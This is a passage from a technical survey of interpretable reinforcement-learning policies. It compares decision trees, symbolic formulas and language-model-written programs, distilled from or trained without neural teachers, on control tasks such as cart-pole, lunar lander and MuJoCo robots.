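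Topin and colleagues tested the method on a three-lane road with one slow, safe lane and two faster lanes with potholes. When the allowed tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, their method stayed in the slow lane, while VIPER still tried to imitate a teacher that changes lanes and scored poorly. One version of their method reached 45.4 of about 50 points with trees whose average depth was just over 1, while unrestricted VIPER trees of depth 6 reached 46.3. On cart-pole, a tree of depth 2 can play perfectly, so copying did not put VIPER at a disadvantage, and both methods scored about 200.

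### Why the learning is hard

*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) sets out the unusual conditions that a network playing this question game must satisfy. It must choose using only the bounds, not the state. It must not remember earlier questions or moves, because a tree always starts again at the root. It must also make the same choice every time it reaches the same node.

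In a partially observable MDP, the agent sees only part of the state. Memory usually helps in such tasks, and an agent without it may need to act randomly to do its best. A policy that can be converted into a tree can use neither memory nor randomness, and learning good memoryless policies remains an open problem. At the root, for example, every state looks the same, so the network must estimate how useful a question is on average over all states. The network may also estimate that a good first question isn't worth its penalty until it has learned to use the answer.

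Kohler and colleagues tried the approach on very simple classification tasks with 16 data points and two inputs, where a tree with four leaves could classify every point correctly. Neither of two standard learning algorithms, modified as Topin and colleagues propose, consistently found the best tree, even though the agent did not have to plan ahead. By replacing the learned estimates with exact calculations, the researchers traced most of the failure to errors in the networks that approximate the policy and its Q-values. They also found a reformulation that removes the partial observability, but it works only for classification.

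*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the argument to algorithms that train trees for a combination of reward and interpretability. It shows that such training can also be seen as learning under partial observability, and argues that this helps explain why training tree policies from scratch is often hard.

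### Gradient training of hard trees

SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trains an axis-aligned tree on the original task, with no penalty for testing inputs. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every input. When the tree acts, each node it reaches applies a yes/no test that compares only the highest-scoring input with its threshold. The straight-through estimator makes the updates approximate, but the tree being trained is the same one that chooses the actions.

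Training can be unstable, especially when a test near the root changes. To counter this, SYMPOL collects more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also uses an ordinary neural network to estimate how good each state is. Only the policy has to be readable, so this network can be as complex as necessary.

The table compares SYMPOL with trees copied from a network and with hardened soft trees. The copied trees come from a version of VIPER without Q-value weights, which the paper found to perform about as well as VIPER for small trees. The scores are averages over five training runs.

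| Task | SYMPOL | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, counting leaves, compared with 60.3 for the copies of depth 5 and 291.6 for those of depth 8. On pendulum, SYMPOL's trees did far better than copies almost six times their size. On acrobot and mountain car, the copies of depth 8 scored slightly higher than SYMPOL, so copying did little harm there. On lunar lander, every small tree scored far below the network. The oblique DTSemNet trees matched their network on that task, which suggests that testing one input at a time is part of the problem, although SYMPOL may also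 have failed to find the best tree.

Direct training also avoids copying a teacher's failures. In a grid world where the agent must find a gap in a barrier of lava, the network scored 0.760 and the depth-8 tree copied from it scored 0.799, while SYMPOL's directly trained tree scored 0.953.

Programs can also be trained without a teacher in a similar way. Qiu and Zhu's π-PRL, as *DiPRL* (2026) describes it, starts with a mixture of the programs that a grammar allows. It uses a policy gradient to adjust both the constants and the weight of each alternative, then selects the most likely program and trains it further. The selected program can perform worse than the mixture, just as a soft tree can perform worse after hardening, and in extreme cases the structure collapses into a trivial program. *DiPRL* adds a penalty during training to push the mixture towards a single program before the selection.

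### When copying is the better choice

Direct training is no substitute for copying when the aim is to explain an existing network, because the resulting tree may follow a different strategy. When the aim is to replace the network, the choice depends mostly on how small the tree must be and whether a full model of the task is available. The strongest evidence for direct training comes from trees with about seven tests, in environments small enough to write down completely. When only a simulator is available, SYMPOL's results favour direct training on some tasks but not others.

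The case for copying is stronger when the tree can be large, because the representation gap shrinks. Fitting a tree to known actions is also fast. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with dtControl, which converts a given policy into an exactly equivalent tree. dtControl took less than two seconds per model on models of up to 10,000 states. Its trees kept the full return but were often several times larger than dtPaynt trees with slightly lower return.

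The two approaches also work together. For a model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt could not find a good small tree from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues started instead with dtControl's exact copy of an optimal policy, which had 236 tests, and had dtPaynt replace its branches one at a time with smaller ones that kept the return high. After 30 minutes, the tree had 22 tests and had lost less than 1 per cent of the optimal performance. On another model, an hour of the same process reduced the tree from 841 tests to 452, which is still far too many for a person to read.

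## Can a controller be reduced to a short formula?

A tree needs many leaves to approximate a smooth control law, whereas a single formula can cover all states. The cart-pole rule *θ* + *Kω*, for example, gives a push for every combination of lean and rotation. Researchers look for such formulas with symbolic regression, which treats both the form of an equation and its constants as unknowns (*Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, 2025). Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants of a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line.

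### How the search works

A search program stores each formula as an expression tree, with operators such as + and × at the nodes and inputs and constants at the ends of the branches. In the tree for *θ* + *Kω*, the plus sign is at the root, with *θ* on one side and the product of *K* and *ω* on the other. To compute an action, a computer must evaluate every branch of an expression tree, whereas it follows only one path through a decision tree.

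A long enough formula can fit almost any data, so the search also has to take length into account. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, count 1 point for each input, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for a division, 4 for an absolute value or an S-shaped tanh function, and 5 for an "if". By this measure *θ* + *Kω* has a complexity of 5, and tanh(*θ* + *Kω*) has a complexity of 9. A simple score to minimise is

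error + *λ* · complexity,

where *λ* sets how much error one point of complexity is worth. Hein and colleagues avoid choosing *λ* by keeping the best formula at every complexity, so an engineer can see what each extra symbol gains.

The search uses genetic programming, which imitates breeding. The program starts with a population of random formulas and scores them. To choose a parent, it draws three formulas at random and takes the best. It then swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another, so *θ* + *Kω* and *x* · *v* might produce *θ* + *v* and *x* · *Kω*. It also makes small changes to the constants of the best formulas, simplifies parts such as 2 + 3, and adds new random formulas to keep the population varied. The cycle runs for 1,000 generations.

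A neural network can also propose the formulas. In *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transformer writes an expression one symbol at a time, within a length limit, and then proposes values for the constants. Training such a network differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward. *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out that a formula search needs to find only one excellent formula, even if it also produces many bad ones.

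### Matching the teacher or earning reward

The error in the score can be either the distance between the formula's actions and the teacher's or the return that the formula fails to achieve. Hein and colleagues compared the two. They first trained neural networks to predict how each task responds to an action, then trained a neural policy inside this learned model. They ran one genetic search for formulas with high return in the same model and another for formulas that matched the neural policy's actions. They then tested all the resulting policies in the original simulators.

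On mountain car, the network had a penalty (its negative return) of 41.0 in the learned model. The formulas found by searching for return had a median penalty of 41.8 from complexity 5 upwards. The shortest formula of all was

force = *v*,

where *v* is the car's velocity. It pushes the car in the direction in which it is already moving. Each push therefore adds energy, and the car swings higher until it clears the hill, though it takes longer than with the better formulas. A reader can also see a weakness at once, because a car standing still at the lowest point of the valley gets no push and stays there.

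On mountain car, imitation worked nearly as well as searching for formulas with high return. On cart-pole, the controller could choose any force up to 10 newtons and also had to bring the cart back to the centre. There, searching for return gave better and more consistent formulas at almost every complexity, and from complexity 11 upwards its median formula beat the network.

The difference was largest on a simulated industrial plant with noise, delayed effects and hidden variables. The controller received six readings from each of 30 time steps, or 180 inputs, and adjusted three settings. Formulas optimized for return again beat the network at complexity 11 and above, whereas Hein and colleagues report that the performance of formulas trained to imitate the network broke down completely.

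The imitation search used populations ten times as large, so a small population is unlikely to explain its poor results. However, its training states came only from the teacher's runs, without a DAgger loop, so the experiment is evidence against behaviour cloning rather than against all imitation. The formulas' lead over the network also calls for caution, because Hein and colleagues think the network had learned to exploit errors in the learned model, which the simpler formulas could not do as easily.

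Searching for formulas that earn a high return takes a lot of computation. One cart-pole run scored 1,000 formulas in each of 1,000 generations, testing each formula for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, for a total of about 100 billion simulated steps. *Kozax* (2025), a genetic programming library, makes such searches faster. Without a teacher, it consistently found formulas that swing up the two-part arm in acrobot.

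### Why a small error can make a controller unstable

Suppose a deviation *x*, such as a pole's lean, grows by 10 per cent per step without control, and the teacher responds with the action −0.2*x*. The next deviation is

1.1*x* − 0.2*x* = 0.9*x*,

so the deviation shrinks. Now suppose a copy responds with −0.08*x*. The next deviation is 1.02*x*, which grows by 2 per cent per step, or about 20,000-fold over 500 steps if nothing limits it.

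The problem is hard to see in the teacher's data. If the teacher keeps *x* around 0.01, the two actions differ by only 0.0012, which is tiny if actions range from −1 to 1. But stability depends on how strongly the action changes with the state, and that response can have a large error even when the error in the action is small.

An average can also hide rare mistakes. A copy that pushes at full force in the wrong direction in one state out of 1,000, but is exact everywhere else, has an average error of 0.002. If that state is critical, the episode may still end there. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) instead searches for formulas using an all-or-nothing reward, given only if a formula is accurate enough on every sample. It does this mainly because a flexible formula can have a low error and still have the wrong structure, which would mislead anyone using it to explain the teacher.

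### Replacing one action at a time

Searching for formulas that earn a high return becomes harder when a controller runs several motors. With a million candidate formulas for each of three motors, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), by Mikel Landajuela and colleagues, presents a method called deep symbolic policy, which uses a trained network to divide the search into parts.

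For a robot with three motors, the network first controls motors 2 and 3 while the search tries formulas for motor 1. The formula that gives the whole robot the highest return controls motor 1 from then on. The search then tries formulas for motor 2, with the network still controlling motor 3. Once motor 3 also has a formula, the robot runs without the network. A second neural network writes the candidate formulas symbol by symbol and learns only from the best formulas in each batch, because the search only has to find one good formula.

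Landajuela and colleagues report that, across eight benchmark tasks, their formulas had a better average rank and a higher average normalised return than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms. But the search doesn't reward agreement with the original network, so the formulas replace the network without explaining it. The formula for motor 1 may also work better with the network controlling the other motors than with the formulas that later take over. IVIPER has a similar weakness, because each of its trees learns alongside expert teammates.

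*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats each action separately, for a policy that manages a mobile network's radio equipment. It fits the rule for each action to the teacher's output, so the fits can run in parallel. A separate module then enforces the constraints that apply to the actions jointly.

Even formulas that start from a teacher's actions can play differently from the teacher. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a game-playing network and the formulas distilled from it followed different trajectories from the same starting state. The formulas sometimes scored higher than the network, especially in games with a simple underlying rule, such as Pong.

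### SINDy-RL: choosing from a list of terms

Genetic programming is slow because it has to search over the form of the equation. SINDy-RL avoids this by starting with a fixed list of terms, such as *x*, *x*² and *xv*, and writing the action as a weighted sum:

action = *c*₁ · (term 1) + *c*₂ · (term 2) + …

SINDy-RL fits the weights in a sum of terms by least squares, removes terms with very small weights, and fits the rest again. The name comes from SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method for discovering equations of motion. SINDy-RL also uses such sums to model the task, so the neural teacher can do most of its training in an approximation of the simulator that takes less computation to run.

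This makes imitation practical where searching for high return would take far too long. *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation of air flowing over a wing as a test. One step of the simulation took about 45 seconds even on four graphics processors.

*SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tested the method on a harder form of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down. The formula copied from the teacher had at most 55 terms, while the teacher had 4,674 parameters. The two performed comparably from 15 slightly different starting states.

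In the 2025 paper, a 66-term formula replaced a network with more than 5,000 parameters for reducing the drag on three rotating cylinders in a flowing fluid. The formula earned more reward than the network in long tests, including tests with faster, more chaotic flows than those used to train the network. Zolman and colleagues also found that such formulas can give smoother control, and that on the hanging-pole task a formula could outperform a network that had overfitted to one trajectory.

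With a single cylinder, the formula reduced drag by only 3.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for the network. Too many inputs cannot have been the cause, because this task had just two, the lift force and its rate of change. The network had learned to apply full control in one direction or the other, with a very narrow zone between them. A polynomial changes gradually, so the formula applied weak control over too wide a zone. The formula also drifted into states with little training data and had difficulty returning, which made its performance worse.

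A different type of formula might have avoided the gradual switch. In *Kozax*, the acrobot controller uses only the sign of a formula's output, so the formula can be smooth while the action still switches abruptly from −1 to 1.

### Four-legged robots

Walking is a harder test because a controller has to coordinate many joints while the feet repeatedly touch and leave the ground. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, copied neural policies for four gaits of a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with a hip, thigh and calf joint in each leg. They collected ten minutes of simulated movement per gait in a DAgger loop. Within each episode, the neural policy and its copy took turns controlling the robot, and the copy gradually took a larger share of the actions.

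They compared formulas with two other kinds of copy. A gradient boosting machine adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. An explainable boosting machine adds up one learned curve per input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that each copy accounts for.

| Gait | Gradient boosting | Explainable boosting | Formula |
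|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Trot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Pace | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Bound | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The unstable copy in the earlier example would have an R² of 0.64, close to the formulas' values here. When the formulas alone controlled the robot, it completed at most a couple of gait cycles. Both kinds of boosted copy kept the robot moving for the full test and generally matched their teachers' returns. The best, a gradient boosting copy of the walking policy, exceeded its teacher's return by more than 10 per cent.

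The formulas performed much better when the network chose every second action. They then generally matched the other copies, and beat them by 12 per cent for pacing and 10 per cent for bounding. The network could evidently correct the formulas' errors before they grew, so a test in which the teacher still takes some of the actions is weak evidence about whether a copy can work alone.

A short formula might still be able to make the robot walk. Acero and Li ran only a short search, and they say that more iterations might help. Their formulas could use sines, tanh functions, squares and cubes but no "if", which may be a handicap when a leg must act differently on the ground and in the air. They also fitted the formulas only to the teacher's actions and never searched for formulas that earn a high return.

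### More inputs, more joints and longer formulas

For methods that start with a list of terms, the list grows quickly with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* inputs has up to

(*n* + *d*)! / (*n*! *d*!)

terms, including the constant. Five inputs at degree 3 give 56 terms, and 70 inputs at degree 2 give 2,556. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (2024) noted that SINDy-RL did not yet scale to tasks with many inputs. For the three-cylinder task, Zolman and colleagues reduced 70 sensor readings to a few combinations that capture most of their variation. This keeps the formula short, but each of its inputs is now a mixture of sensors, which is harder to interpret than a single reading.

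Genetic programming can leave out most inputs. The plant controllers of Hein and colleagues had 180 inputs available, but three equations with a combined complexity of 21 to 29 were enough to show how they worked. In all ten separate runs, the equation for one setting combined that setting's value from two to four steps earlier with the external load on the plant. The cart-pole formulas also agreed closely on which inputs to use and in what proportions. Such agreement is some evidence that a formula reflects the task rather than an accident of one search.

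How easily a person can read a formula depends on how its inputs combine, as well as on its length. In a weighted sum of a few named inputs, each input appears once, so its weight shows how the action changes when that input rises. In the 55-term formula for the hanging pole, the angular velocity can appear in 21 terms, most of which multiply it by other inputs. A person could compute one action by hand, but could not say how faster rotation changes the action without knowing the rest of the state. The walking formulas were longer, with up to 90 terms per policy, and Acero and Li did not analyse them, partly because of their length.

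## Can a language model write the policy as code?

The 55-term formula for the hanging pole is hard to read because a fitting procedure chose its terms. A language model writes code more like a programmer, with named quantities, separate cases and comments. It can also use information about the task from its training text. Researchers have used such models to write policies for grid worlds, simulated vehicles and Atari games, but few of these programs are copies of a neural agent.

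### Write, run, revise

The prompt describes what the agent observes, which actions it has and how it earns reward. It also specifies the form of the answer, usually a Python function that takes a state and returns an action. The language model writes a candidate program, and the simulator runs it for several episodes. The next prompt contains the program, its score and often a record of what went wrong, and the model writes a revised version. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

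Many systems use an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of programs and makes new ones from the best, as in genetic programming. The language model makes the new programs by changing or combining existing ones. If the prompt contains useful information, the model can base its changes on that information instead of making them at random.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three searches of this kind on lunar lander, each making about 45 requests to GPT-4o. Two gave the model little beyond earlier programs and their scores, and averaged 9.1 and 6.2 points. The third, EvoEngineer, added episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and averaged 66.6. Some of that gain may come from the hints rather than from the statistics and failure descriptions.

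*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) better isolated the effect of feedback. Its system, MLES, shows the language model pictures of how each parent program behaved. On car racing, where 100 means completing every track perfectly, MLES averaged 96.4 on new tracks. A similar search that started from the same programs but didn't use the pictures averaged 79.3.

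### Where the behaviour comes from

Guo and Hu and their colleagues search for programs that earn a high return without using a trained agent. These programs can replace a neural policy but can't explain how one works.

To copy a trained agent, a researcher would put the agent's states and actions in the prompt and score each program by how closely it matches those actions, as Verma and colleagues did in their search. Only a program made this way is a surrogate in the same sense as a VIPER tree. Examples are hard to find. Hu and colleagues considered comparing MLES with distillation but decided against it because distillation has a different goal and needs a trained network first.

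A language model may also hide a policy's flaws by writing a standard controller instead of an accurate copy. Suppose a cart-pole network ignores the pole's angle and reacts only to how fast it rotates. The language model's training data probably includes many cart-pole controllers, so it may write the usual rule, *θ* + *Kω*, which agrees with the network in most ordinary states. The program would then describe how a good agent balances a pole and hide the fact that this network ignores the angle.

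Other researchers use the language model as the teacher. A language model can choose an agent's actions directly, but querying it at every step is slow and expensive, so they have it write its strategy once as a program. *AutoHarness* (2026) did this for 16 single-player text games, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and an average of 89 rounds of revision. It compared the programs with GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which chose each move as it played. The programs did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. They cost almost nothing to run, while the tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

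Even here, the search usually selects programs by reward, without checking whether they act as the language model would. "Distillation" then means that knowledge passes from the model to the program, though the two may behave differently.

### Starting a search on Karel

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the starting programs for a search in Karel, the grid world in which LEAPS was tested. GPT-4 often made grammatical errors in the Karel language, so the method, LLM-GS, has GPT-4 write in a restricted form of Python and then converts the result. Hill climbing then edits the best programs. It starts by trying 32 variations at a time and gradually increases to 2,048, on the assumption that a good first draft needs only small repairs.

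GPT-4 solved several of the easier tasks without search. On *DoorKey*, where the agent must pick up a key in one room and then place it on a marker in the next, its best programs averaged 0.63 out of 1. One draft had the right two stages but moved around the rooms badly, and the search repaired the movement. LLM-GS reached a perfect score after testing about 500,000 programs, each on 32 versions of the task. Most earlier search methods still scored about 0.5 after a million programs.

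Asking GPT-4 to revise its own programs was much less effective. Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of feedback on *DoorKey*, including traces of the agent's movements, and the programs stopped improving after about two rounds of 32. Their main comparison includes only other program search methods, so it doesn't show whether the programs beat a neural agent.

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* found that a plain symbolic search, run on a laptop with no language model, still did substantially better than a coding agent running the newer GPT-5.5. The agent tested an average of 539 policies per game and scored 0.76 on a normalised scale. It often settled on one approach too early.

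### Comparisons with neural agents

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm for training neural policies, and most of these studies use it as the baseline. Guo and colleagues extended EvoEngineer to about 200 requests and a million simulator steps, the same number of steps as PPO. The resulting 59-line program averaged 144 points on lunar lander, against 214 for PPO, but it scored at least 200, the threshold for success, in 70 per cent of episodes, against 60 per cent.

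The averages suggest that this is not better reliability, although the paper presents it that way. If 70 per cent of the program's episodes scored at least 200, the other 30 per cent averaged at most 12 points. Most of PPO's unsuccessful episodes could have scored just under 200. The program also scored well below the hard oblique trees of Panda and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues gave MLES and PPO the same number of episodes, 10,000 on lunar lander and 8,000 on car racing. MLES made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini. On lunar lander, a score above 1 means every landing succeeded.

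| Policy | Lunar lander, training | Lunar lander, new | Car racing, training | Car racing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

MLES did about as well as PPO. On lunar lander, its score fell more than PPO's on new landings, perhaps because the search had overfit the program to the five landings used in training.

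*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) ran a wider test of ten language models on 27 tasks, from Blackjack to simulated walking robots. On a scale from 0 to 1, programs written with Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.728, PPO averaged 0.656 and the simple starting programs averaged 0.204. Programs written with five of the ten models beat PPO.

Most of the lead came from the 11 tasks with a short list of actions, where the programs scored 0.864 and PPO 0.733. Several of these are grid puzzles with a known map, where a program can plan a route directly. On the 16 tasks with continuous actions, the programs scored 0.633 and PPO 0.603. PPO was trained only once per task, for at most a million steps, which is short for a simulated humanoid. Training PPO on all the tasks took 5 hours, while developing the best programs took 23 hours.

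*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, by Kuang, Rong and colleagues, reports that Python programs refined by a language model are competitive with deep reinforcement learning on Atari games. *Learning Beyond Gradients*, a personal blog post by Weng (2026), gives figures for 57 Atari games. A coding agent running GPT-5.4 worked on each game six times without human help, three times from screen images and three times from the console's memory. On a scale where 1 is a human player's score, the median score after about 9.7 million game steps was 0.81 from images and 0.59 from memory. Two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps.

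After one million steps, the programs were clearly ahead of PPO. But Weng counts only game steps, not the computation the coding agent used to read logs and write code. The coding agent also had information about which game it was playing, whereas PPO had to learn to recognize a ball or an enemy from scratch.

### A policy tree for a shared kitchen

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write decision trees for *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. One tree predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's task. For example, if a soup is ready and the partner is likely to deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next one.

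In Co-π-tree, the language model writes the trees as text and then translates them into Python. After each trial, it reads a record of the episode, identifies a branch that caused problems and proposes a fix. Co-π-tree keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one.

Zhang and colleagues paired each method with six kinds of neural partner. The table gives average rewards when the tested agent played in the first of the two positions.

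| Kitchen | Co-π-tree | Best neural agent | Best agent querying a language model during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 182.3 | 175.8 | 174.5 |
| Coordination ring | 165.9 | 152.0 | 155.7 |
| Counter circuit | 117.8 | 85.0 | 108.8 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 274.6 | 187.5 | 256.7 |
| Forced coordination | 62.7 | 56.3 | 64.3 |

Co-π-tree's headline gain of 35.4 per cent is over the average of all the other methods, including weak ones, so its lead over the best competitor is usually smaller. In the second position in the forced-coordination kitchen, it scored only 35.6, while the best neural agent scored 61.3. It decided 97 per cent faster than the agents that query a language model during play.

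The prediction tree may matter less than a reader might assume. With neural partners, a version whose action tree ignored the prediction did better than the full version in six of the ten combinations of kitchen and position. But with human partners, the full version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens.

### What the language model already knew

If a solution was in the language model's training data, the loop may retrieve it rather than discover it. Zheng and colleagues found that the first successful revision accounted for 69 per cent of the total improvement on average, and for all of it in nearly a third of the runs that improved. They describe this as sudden insight, but recalling a standard controller would produce the same pattern.

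Hu and colleagues also ran MLES without a starting program. On lunar lander, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.67 on the training landings, compared with 1.09 with a starting program. The newer GPT-5-mini scored 1.01 without one, so it could supply much of what people had provided in the starting program.

Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised solutions by questioning it and by checking whether solutions were public before its release. They also invented two new Karel tasks, on which LLM-GS still needed fewer trials than ordinary hill climbing. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had just memorised the answers, although it could still use general knowledge of mazes and programming, which is useful for writing a program to replace a network.

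### Can people read the result?

Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review the generated policies. The students said they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful, though a helpful comment can still be wrong. Nobody tested whether the students could predict an action from the code, a test that Silva and colleagues ran with cart-pole trees.

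The lunar lander policy that Guo and colleagues print seems to contain a rule whose comment is wrong. At medium height, the policy fires the right engine if the craft is to the right of the pad and moving further right. According to the comment, this corrects the drift. Elsewhere, the policy fires the same engine to reduce a positive angle, which in this simulator means a lean to the left. The engine therefore turns the craft to the right, and the main engine pushes a craft that leans right further right, so the rule appears to make the drift worse. The printed code is a simplified excerpt, so other lines may compensate, but a reader who trusted the comment would have no reason to check. Reversing the rule and repeating the landings would show whether it makes the drift worse.

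Co-π-tree has a similar weakness because the text tree that people read and the Python code that controls the agent are separate outputs of the language model. The model is instructed to preserve the tree's logic, but this does not guarantee that the code matches the tree.

Length is a poor guide to readability. Weng argues that 500 lines in clearly separated parts can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. One rule in his *Breakout* program is easy to follow despite its odd constants. If the score hasn't changed for 1,024 steps, the paddle aims up to 12 pixels off its usual target to knock the ball out of a repeating path. The rule raised the score from 387 to 507, and later changes brought it to the maximum of 864. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best program was a fixed sequence of 86 blocks of actions. The sequence is easy to read, but it contains no rule for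 what to do if something changes.

Some programs also leave the difficult part to a function that the reader doesn't see. Co-π-tree chooses tasks such as "pick up an onion", and a hand-written executor finds the route and makes the moves. Weng's program for a simulated four-legged robot starts from a rhythmic gait. At every step, it tries dozens of small changes to the gait in a copy of the physics simulator and uses the best one, which helped raise its score from about 3,200 to 6,000. A reader can follow the procedure but can't work out a single action without running the simulator. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) allows its coding agent to write only explicit control rules, because the agent could otherwise write a neural network.

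A program that works from images also needs code to interpret them. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a 153-line program that plays a tile-merging game by checking colours at fixed places on the screen. Its rule for choosing a move is short, but the program depends on one screen layout and one set of colours. A reader who looked only at the rule would not expect a new colour scheme to break the program.

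## How much performance does a readable policy give up?

Most studies test one method on a few tasks, which makes it hard to judge how much performance readable policies generally lose. In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks into about 40,000 small policies of four kinds: linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and very small neural networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games, where the policies took lists of objects as input.

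They rewrote the copies as plain Python and compared their return, time to compute an action, and size in bytes. The rewriting matters because a software library can hide a lot of arithmetic. With a library, the 50-parameter cart-pole network needs only a few short lines of code, and fast compiled routines do its 40 multiplications. In plain Python, all 40 appear in the code and add to the running time.

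The readable copies usually matched their neural teachers on classic control tasks, but they performed worse on average on the MuJoCo robots and the Atari games. The best kind of policy differed from task to task, so a researcher who tries only trees may miss a better linear policy. The clearest failure was *Seaquest*, a submarine game with 180 inputs, which none of the copies solved.

An average over thousands of copies describes a typical copy, but an engineer who needs one controller will pick the best. The *Seaquest* result is more informative for that engineer because even the best copy failed. However, only about 1 per cent of the copies were of policies for Atari games, and a larger tree might still play *Seaquest* well.

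### Trees with a thousand leaves

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic started with much larger trees, of up to 1,024 leaves. They used the distillation method from an earlier paper by Kohler's group, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reports that its tree programs match their teachers. The table gives some of Ringer and Tokic's average returns before pruning, with the spread after the ±.

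| Task | Inputs | Action | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | one of 2 | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 number | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | one of 4 | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 8 | 2 numbers | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 numbers | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 numbers | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
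| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 17 | 6 numbers | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The half-cheetah tree lost 44 per cent of its teacher's return and the walker tree lost 54 per cent. The walker's return also varied widely, probably because a fall ends the episode early, whereas a half-cheetah can carry on after stumbling. The walker tree still met the threshold of 1,500 for solving its task. Ringer and Tokic chose that threshold because there is no official one, and they advise caution in using it.

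The half-cheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues trained in 2018 lost far less, scoring 4,014 against its teacher's 4,189. It kept its score by growing to 9,757 nodes, far more than anyone would read. Of these, 4,879 were leaves, nearly five times as many as Ringer and Tokic allowed.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because Ringer and Tokic's teacher earned more than twice as much reward as the 2018 teacher, and a slow run may be easier to copy than a fast one. Their tree also earned more than the 2018 tree despite being much smaller, though the two papers may have used different versions of the task.

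### What makes a policy hard to copy

The swimmer tree matched its teacher, so continuous actions alone do not explain the losses. The number of joints probably matters more. If each leaf holds one fixed set of torques, a tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 different sets. With six joints, three torque levels per joint give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and four levels give 4,096. Trees with a linear formula in each leaf, such as ORCAID's, avoid this limit.

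Having many inputs is also a problem for a small tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves makes ten tests before it acts, so no path can test all 17 of half-cheetah's inputs even once. But the difficulty depends on how many of the inputs a good decision needs. Three short formulas controlled Hein and colleagues' industrial plant well, though it had 180 inputs, as many as *Seaquest*. In *Seaquest*, a good decision may depend on the positions of several enemies and divers relative to the submarine. Axis-aligned tests express relative positions poorly. Oblique trees can test them directly, yet they did not solve the game either, so the limits of axis-aligned tests can explain only part of the failure.

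Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the losses on half-cheetah and the walker, but they did not grow larger trees to check. Drift may also have contributed. They describe fitting each tree to states and actions the teacher generated, and mention no rounds in which the tree collected its own data.

### Pruning by visit count

Distilled trees often have more leaves than they need. The cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task requires because the leaf limit allowed it, but the mountain-car trees never had more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

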